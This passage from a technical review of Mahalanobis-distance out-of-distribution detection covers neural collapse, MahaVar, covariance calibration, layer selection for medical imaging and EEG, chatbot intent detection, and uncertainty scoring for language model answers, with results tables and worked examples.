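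Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier related these rankings to neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. When training continues long after a classifier fits its training data, four things tend to happen together:

- The features of each class contract towards their class mean.
- The class means become equally far from the overall mean and equally far from one another.
- The classifier's weights line up with the class means, measured from the overall mean.
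- Classification becomes equivalent to choosing the nearest class mean.

Complete collapse would leave no spread within classes, so the tied covariance would be zero and the Mahalanobis distance undefined. Real networks collapse only partly, and to different degrees. The measured mismatch between weights and class means, where zero is perfect alignment, was 0.03 to 0.13 for the VGG-13 networks and 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformers. Scores based on prototypes did better with strong collapse, while residual and reconstruction scores did better with weak collapse. Pretraining may leave variation in a transformer's features that fine-tuning does not remove and that residual scores can use.

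Models with similar collapse measurements had similar detector rankings, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore trained a predictor on the VGG-13 networks that takes eight collapse measurements and returns a shortlist of detectors. They applied it to ResNet-18 networks and measured the gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best of all 22. This gap was 55% to 80% smaller than for the best single detector, CTM, which uses class prototypes.

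That comparison overstates how well the predictor works, because it scored each shortlist of about eight detectors by whichever one turned out best on the OOD data, which a user could not know in advance. Random shortlists of the same size achieved more than half of the improvement. The predictor beat them on the ResNet-18 networks, but did only about as well as they did on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers. So far, collapse measurements have been useful for selecting detectors only between related convolutional networks.

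### Using the variance of the class distances

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, used neural collapse to improve the Mahalanobis score itself. An ID feature should be close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances to the classes should vary a lot. An OOD feature is more likely to be at similar distances from many classes. With the sign used here, the MahaVar score is

minₖ Dₖ² − α Var(D₁², D₂², …),

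where the variance runs over the classes and every feature has length one. A large variance lowers the score.

For example, suppose there are ten classes and two features, each with a squared distance of 10 to the nearest class mean. The first feature has a squared distance of 110 to each of the other nine means, and the second has 60. Both get the same Mahalanobis score, but the variances of their ten squared distances are 900 and 225. With α = 0.01, the first feature scores 1 and the second 7.75.

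Kim and Yoon proved bounds on this variance for the ordinary squared distance. If C class means are all a distance K apart and an ID feature lies exactly at its own mean, one squared distance is 0 and the other C − 1 are K². Their variance is

(C − 1)K⁴ / C².

They also derived the variance for any feature of length one, with length measured from the overall mean. When the class means are perfectly arranged, this variance is proportional to the share of the feature's squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by those means. In this ideal case, the variance term therefore penalises features for lying outside a subspace, as ViM's residual does, but the subspace is built from class means instead of principal components.

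The table gives averages over five OOD sets and three ImageNet networks.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ViM | 85.9% | 54.7% |
| MD | 80.2% | 62.9% |
| MD with variance term | 86.8% | 52.3% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.8% | 47.4% |
| MahaVar | 88.6% | 44.7% |

The variance term raised AUROC by 6.5 points without length scaling but by only 0.9 points with it, so the two changes seem to correct much of the same problem. The variance alone had an AUROC of just 59.9%.

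The gain also depended on the number of feature dimensions. A thousand class means can be equally spaced only in 999 or more dimensions. AUROC rose by about 1.2 points on the ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, and on a Swin transformer with 1,024, but by only 0.3 points on a vision transformer with 768.

MahaVar can also make detection worse. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on house numbers, FPR95 rose from 60.2% with Mahalanobis++ to 83.9% with MahaVar. Kim and Yoon chose α using OOD validation images, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. A version that replaces the weighted difference with a ratio needs no α and did slightly better on the ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 40.0% compared with 41.3%.

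### Forcing tighter classes during training

Even if compact classes help detection, training for them can make it worse. CenterLoss trains for compactness by adding a penalty for the distance between each training feature and the centre of its class. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) found that this penalty raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered its average OOD AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%.

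The evidence is weak. Ray trained the version without CenterLoss only once. Five runs with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.85 points, and the best of them reached 94.5%, almost as high as the run without it. The detector also combined the Mahalanobis distance with a cosine similarity and the entropy of the class probabilities in a small network trained on examples of noise and house numbers, so its results don't measure the Mahalanobis distance alone. House numbers were also one of the three OOD test sets, though Ray used different images for training and testing.

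Ray suggests that very tight classes compress the space between clusters and make the covariance harder to invert, but does not test either explanation. Tighter classes alone should make OOD inputs easier to detect. If training halves every ID deviation from the class means without moving the OOD features, the covariance shrinks to a quarter. ID scores then stay the same, while the squared Mahalanobis distance from an OOD feature to a given class mean quadruples. CenterLoss can do harm if it also pulls OOD features towards the class means. For example, a network that learns to cluster cats tightly might also pull OOD dogs towards the cat mean.

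MahaVar's results do not conflict with Ray's, because MahaVar uses whatever collapse a trained network already has. However, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite an experiment by Harun and colleagues in which stronger collapse improved OOD detection but made features less useful on other distributions.

### Adjusting the covariance for each input

A covariance matrix from training data has the same value for every test input. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, argue that unusual training images can inflate the variance in some directions, which makes the Mahalanobis score less sensitive to OOD inputs that deviate the same way. They therefore change the matrix for each input. After scaling the feature to length one, they take its part u in the residual space, the directions with the least variance, and replace Σ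 with

Σ − uuᵀ.

Restricting the change to the residual space protects the directions that carry most of the information about the classes.

A standard formula for the inverse shows the effect on the squared distance. With δ = z − μₖ as before, it becomes

D² + (δᵀΣ⁻¹u)² / (1 − p), with p = uᵀΣ⁻¹u.

The user can compute this without inverting a new matrix for every input. If p is below 1, the added term is positive and increases the distance, as Guo and colleagues intend, but the term is negative and reduces the distance if p is above 1. They found that p is far above 1 on ImageNet features, and their argument that the squared distance stays positive relies on this.

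Suppose the residual space has a single direction with a variance of 0.04, the class mean is zero there, and the feature's coordinate is 0.5. Then p = 0.25/0.04 = 6.25, which is also this direction's usual contribution to D². The adjusted variance is 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21, so the contribution becomes 0.25/(−0.21), or about −1.2. With more directions, a large p removes nearly all of the deviation along u in whitened coordinates. The residual's length then hardly affects the score, but its direction relative to the class mean still does.

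This is almost the opposite of ViM, which gives long residuals higher scores. Greater sensitivity therefore cannot explain the method's success when p is large. The method may instead help by reducing noise from low-variance directions, the problem that Ren and colleagues identified in 2021. In one of the examples Guo and colleagues plotted, a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on house numbers, the adjustment made the scores less variable and reduced the overlap between ID and OOD inputs.

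The benefit depended strongly on the network. Averaged over six OOD datasets, FPR95 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 was 80.6% for the Mahalanobis score, 65.9% for ViM and 51.8% for the calibrated distance. Much of that improvement came from scaling the features to length one, which alone lowered the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 to 60.4%. On a vision transformer, the three detectors were nearly tied, at 27.1%, 27.3% and 26.9%.

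## Up to 2026: Medical data, text and the choice of layer

The penultimate layer was the safer default for ImageNet classifiers, but it is a weaker choice on medical data. A network can learn to recognise one disease without encoding a pacemaker or a change of scanner, so information about either may be weakened before it reaches the penultimate layer. Lower layers still respond to edges, brightness and texture, regardless of the diagnosis.

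### Chest X-rays at every depth of a network

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, computed a Mahalanobis score after every operation in a ResNet-18, such as each convolution and ReLU. They used a separate covariance matrix for each class instead of a tied one. The network had learned to distinguish X-rays of enlarged hearts from those of collapsed lungs. To create OOD images, they added a grey square or a white ring at a random position. The squares were easier to detect in earlier layers than at the penultimate layer, where AUROC was poor. The ring was easiest to detect at a different depth, and layer weights optimised for one artefact made the other harder to detect.

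They then tested two real changes on networks trained to recognise fluid around the lungs. In the first, the training X-rays showed no medical devices and the OOD X-rays showed pacemakers. In the second, the training X-rays came from men and the OOD X-rays from women. Both are covariate shifts, since the diagnostic task stays the same. The table gives AUROCs.

| Score | Pacemakers, ResNet-18 | Women, ResNet-18 | Pacemakers, VGG-16 | Women, VGG-16 |
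|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 58.4% | 57.0% | 58.3% | 56.6% |
| MD, penultimate layer | 57.1% | 55.6% | 55.8% | 55.2% |
| MD, sum over all layers | 64.5% | 64.3% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| MD, sum without the penultimate layer | 71.4% | 70.3% | 67.4% | 66.7% |
| MD, best single layer | 75.1% | 72.2% | 76.4% | 76.3% |

The penultimate layer was barely better than chance, and leaving it out of the sum raised AUROC by up to 7 points. This one term among dozens probably had so much influence because its scores varied more than the others'. The last row is an upper limit, since finding the best layer required the OOD images. On the ResNet-18, the best layer for pacemakers was not the best for women.

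Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore proposed using several detectors at different depths. They divided the network into four parts at the points where it reduces the image's resolution. Within each part, they standardised each layer's score by its mean and standard deviation on training images, then added the standardised scores. On the ResNet-18, the fourth part's scores detected pacemakers best, with an AUROC of 76.1%, and the third part's scores detected women best, with 70.8%.

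The combined system flags an image if any of the four scores exceeds its own threshold. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ID images accepted and the share of OOD images flagged, was 71.4% over both tasks. A single weighted sum of layers reached 68.1%. But Anthony and Kamnitsas searched for the four thresholds on the same OOD tasks, and they present the result as an upper bound. A user with only ID data also has to account for false alarms from all four detectors. If four independent detectors each accept 95% of ID images, the system accepts only about 81% (0.95⁴). To accept 95% overall, each detector would have to accept about 98.7%, and so would miss more OOD images.

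### Carrying layer weights from one OOD set to another

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 post-hoc detectors on tissue slides, videos of gallbladder surgery and brain scans. On near-OOD inputs, the 2018 layer ensemble had the highest average AUROC, at 96.1%, followed by ViM at 80.7%, the residual alone at 79.8% and the Mahalanobis score on the penultimate layer at 78.6%. RMD had 63.9%, maximum softmax probability 53.2% and energy 48.8%.

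The logits were often misleading. The surgical classifier gave its "grasper" label an average probability of 79% on ID images, but 94% on the images from one OOD dataset that it classified as graspers. Poor logits also worsened ViM's results, as they did in the tests by Di Salvo and colleagues. On frames with a medium amount of smoke, the energy score had an AUROC of 23.7%, and ViM did noticeably worse than its residual alone.

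The ensemble's lead should be discounted somewhat, because Gutbrod and colleagues tuned its layer weights on validation images from the same near-OOD datasets it was tested on. Its performance also seems to depend on differences in how the images were recorded. It almost perfectly detected slides that differed from the training data in cell type, species, scanner and institution, but did much worse on slides that differed only in cell type.

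Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, fitted weights for four blocks of a ResNet on one OOD dataset at a time and tested them on all the others. Some shifts in the tissue slides favoured shallow blocks, the surgical videos favoured intermediate ones, and ImageNet favoured deep ones. Even SSB-hard and NINCO, both near-OOD sets for ImageNet, led to different weights. Ensemble weights tuned on one kind of anomaly may therefore not suit any other.

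Their own detector, PRISM, joins features from several layers before it computes any score:

1. It averages each layer's output over all image positions and scales the resulting vector to length one.
2. It joins these vectors into a single long vector.
3. It finds the 512 directions in which the joined training vectors vary most. Inside this subspace it computes a Mahalanobis score with class means and a tied covariance, and outside it the squared length ρ² of the residual.
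4. It multiplies the two, so the score is MD × ρ².

ViM needs the constant α to balance the residual against the energy, but a product does not, because multiplying either factor by a fixed positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. PRISM also does not use the logits, which helps when they are misleading, and it estimates everything from ID data.

The table gives AUROCs from Krumpl and colleagues. Only the layer ensemble used OOD examples to set its weights.

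| Detector | Tissue slides, near OOD | Surgical video, near OOD | Surgical video, far OOD | Brain scans, near OOD | ImageNet, SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 63.2% | 76.5% | 51.5% | 96.2% | 70.4% |
| ViM | 64.4% | 62.7% | 43.3% | 98.5% | 57.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 63.1% | 56.5% | 66.6% | 99.6% | 75.4% |
| Layer ensemble | 90.6% | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.7% | 43.2% |
| PRISM | 76.2% | 85.4% | 92.5% | 99.9% | 68.8% |

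Of the detectors in the table that used no OOD examples, PRISM did best on the medical data, but its FPR95 on near-OOD surgical video was 75%. On SSB-hard, it did worse than Mahalanobis++ applied to the penultimate layer alone. Using lower layers can still make detection less accurate when OOD images differ from the training images in meaning.

Most of PRISM's advantage came from joining the layers' features into one vector. Averaged over the large benchmarks, Mahalanobis++ had an AUROC of 88.4% on the penultimate layer. This rose to 90.1% when Krumpl and colleagues computed it in each layer and combined the scores with equal weights. A Mahalanobis score on the joined vector reached 92.8%, and PRISM reached 93.5%. Joining may help because a joint covariance includes the correlations between layers. Suppose two features from different layers each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their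 correlation is 0.9. An input at (1.5, −1.5) is only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean in each feature, so the separate squared distances add up to 4.5. The joint squared distance is 45, because the two features rarely deviate this far in opposite directions.

The two medical comparisons report different AUROCs for ViM on near-OOD surgical video, 81.1% in Gutbrod and colleagues and 62.7% in Krumpl and colleagues, although their figures for the Mahalanobis score, the residual and energy agree to within 0.1 points. The most likely cause is a different choice of D, the dimension of the principal space. ViM was insensitive to D on the ImageNet networks that Wang and colleagues tested, but that may not hold for a small medical classifier with poor logits.

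### When a shift makes inputs look more typical

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a network to classify two-second segments of hospital recordings as normal or abnormal. They altered the test recordings in ways that can happen by accident, such as by plugging electrodes into the wrong sockets. The table gives AUROCs for some of the strongest alterations.

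| Alteration | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 38.3% | 45.1% | 65.4% |
| All channels shuffled | 52.6% | 39.1% | 77.5% |
| Voltages measured against a single electrode | 51.7% | 43.5% | 85.1% |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz weakened (low-pass filter) | 51.1% | 53.6% | 54.1% |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz weakened (high-pass filter) | 44.6% | 68.4% | 28.5% |

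On this dataset, the Mahalanobis score beat all four detectors based on the classifier's outputs at every level of resampling, channel shuffling and re-referencing (changing the electrodes that voltages are measured against). On a second dataset, of patients with and without dementia, one of the four did slightly better under stronger resampling. But under high-pass filtering, the Mahalanobis score usually ranked altered recordings as more typical than unaltered ones. Its AUROC fell as the filter got stronger, to 28.5% on the first dataset and 15.3% on the second.

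A score can fall below chance in this way if the shift narrows the cloud of features. Let λᵢ be the variance of the training features along axis i, sᵢ the variance after the shift, and δᵢ the distance that the centre moves along that axis. The average squared Mahalanobis distance after the shift is

(s₁ + δ₁²)/λ₁ + (s₂ + δ₂²)/λ₂ + ….

Without a shift, every term is 1 and the sum is d, the number of dimensions. The average drops below d if smaller variances subtract more than the movement of the centre adds. For example, if a shift pulls every feature 10% closer to its class mean in a Gaussian model with 64 dimensions, all squared distances fall by 19%. Their average drops from 64 to about 52, and the AUROC is about 20%.

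High-pass filtering may well have this effect, because low frequencies carry much of an EEG signal's power and removing them makes recordings more alike. Bomatter and Gouk do not give a cause, but they found a similar failure in a generative model trained on the recordings themselves, which assigned its highest likelihoods to completely flat segments.

One remedy is to flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. In the 64-dimensional example, ranking inputs by how far their score is from 64 would raise the AUROC from 20% to about 65%. Bomatter and Gouk tested this idea on the generative model's likelihoods, but not on the Mahalanobis score. Under the strongest low-pass filter, it raised the AUROC from 1.6% to 97.5%, but under the strongest high-pass filter, the AUROC reached only 54.6%.

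Their best detector, SITN, also uses the generative model. It converts a recording into noise and checks whether the noise looks Gaussian. Its AUROC was 87.2% under the strongest high-pass filter and at least 94% in the other four rows of the table.

The study also distinguishes detecting unfamiliar inputs from predicting errors. The classifier was 80.5% accurate on unaltered recordings, but 67.5% accurate when half of the recordings had the wrong sampling rate. Rejecting recordings that SITN flagged restored accuracy to 80.7%, whereas rejecting those with low softmax confidence raised it only to 69.3%. On unaltered recordings alone, softmax confidence raised accuracy to 83.8%, compared with 80.8% for SITN.

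### Unseen requests to a chatbot

The first distance scores for text used classifiers much like those for images. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) studied intent classifiers, which sort chatbot requests into categories such as asking about the weather. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, and computed the usual Mahalanobis score with one mean per intent. On a dataset with 150 intents, this score had an FPR95 of 7.3%, compared with 12.5% for maximum softmax probability. It also did better on the other datasets.

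Fine-tuning had arranged the features in a way that suits the Mahalanobis score. The class means were almost perpendicular and nearly equal in length, and the examples in each class lay close to their mean, much as in neural collapse. Unfamiliar requests stood out in the low-variance directions only after fine-tuning. A simpler convolutional network had less orderly features, and on one dataset its Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 87.1%, against 93.7% for maximum softmax probability. Even with RoBERTa, the score had trouble with unsupported requests that were similar in meaning to supported ones. For example, a chatbot that could send text messages but not read them accepted requests to read a friend's message.

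New chatbots often have only a few examples per intent. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples for each of 12 intents. Sixty examples can vary along at most 59 directions in the 768-dimensional feature space, so a pseudo-inverse of their covariance ignores at least 709 directions. The AUROC was 85.0%, and it rose to 98.9% when they estimated the covariance from about 30,000 examples without retraining the network. This supports Tajwar and colleagues' explanation for poor results with little data.

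Shrinkage recovers much of the loss without extra data. With γ = 0.1, Talur and colleagues raised the AUROC from 85.1% to 94.4% on the same dataset, and from 71.4% to 94.9% when they merged the 12 intents into three. With 150 intents (750 examples), the gain was only half a percentage point.

### Generated text: unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A model that writes summaries or translations has no classes from which to compute means. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) instead used one mean for all training inputs and another for all training outputs. They represented each text by averaging the final-layer vectors of its tokens, the words or word fragments that the model processes. The score of an input or output is its Mahalanobis distance from the corresponding mean.

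The relative score, like RMD, subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian, but this Gaussian is fitted to other data, such as a broad collection of web pages. Deviations that RMD would cancel can therefore still count. If a feature has the same mean in both datasets but a standard deviation of 1 in the training data and 2 in the background data, a deviation of 3 from that mean adds 9 − 2.25 = 6.75 to the score. Because the score compares two real distributions, it is suited to detecting OOD inputs that resemble the background data.

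Ren and colleagues took a model trained to summarise BBC news and tested it on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Perplexity, which is high when the model assigns its own output a low probability, had an AUROC of 42.4%. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 65.1% on inputs and 94.4% on outputs, and the relative score had 82.8% and 95.8%. For translation, the relative score on inputs had AUROCs above 95% for computing texts and film subtitles, but 38.9% for legal texts. The legal texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, which may have made them hard to distinguish from it.

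For general-purpose chatbots, even the training inputs are usually unavailable, and they cover so many subjects that one mean would describe them poorly. Users also tend to care more about whether the answer is right than whether the question is unusual, and a model may answer a very ordinary question wrongly by repeating a common misconception.

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured distance from the model's own good answers:

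1. The model answers a set of training prompts, and a quality measure scores each answer, for example by comparing it with a reference.
2. In each layer, the method computes the mean and covariance of the token vectors from answers above a quality threshold.
3. For a new answer, it computes every token's Mahalanobis distance and averages over the tokens, which gives one number per layer.
4. It reduces these numbers to ten principal components, from which a linear regression predicts the answer's quality. One version also uses the probability that the model gave to the answer.

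The regression does not require choosing one layer in advance, which helps because the best layer can change with the task. But it learns from labelled good and bad answers, so it is a supervised error predictor built on Mahalanobis distances rather than an OOD detector that needs only ID data. Its layer weights could also overfit to one kind of task, as layer weights did in the medical ensembles.

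Earlier Mahalanobis scores used a single vector per answer. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024), for instance, averages the final-layer vectors of all generated tokens and measures the distance to one training mean. Such scores had done worse than simple baselines when used to decide which answers to reject. Vazhentsev and colleagues report substantial improvements over existing methods on eleven datasets, including summaries, medical questions and school mathematics, and good generalisation to new kinds of data. They used two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

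It is still unclear how well ViM would work on such hidden states. A language model computes new logits for every token, so the virtual class would become an extra "unfamiliar" token at each position. The energy at a position also partly reflects how many continuations are plausible there. That number can be large even in an ordinary sentence, and it is a weak indicator of whether the answer is true.
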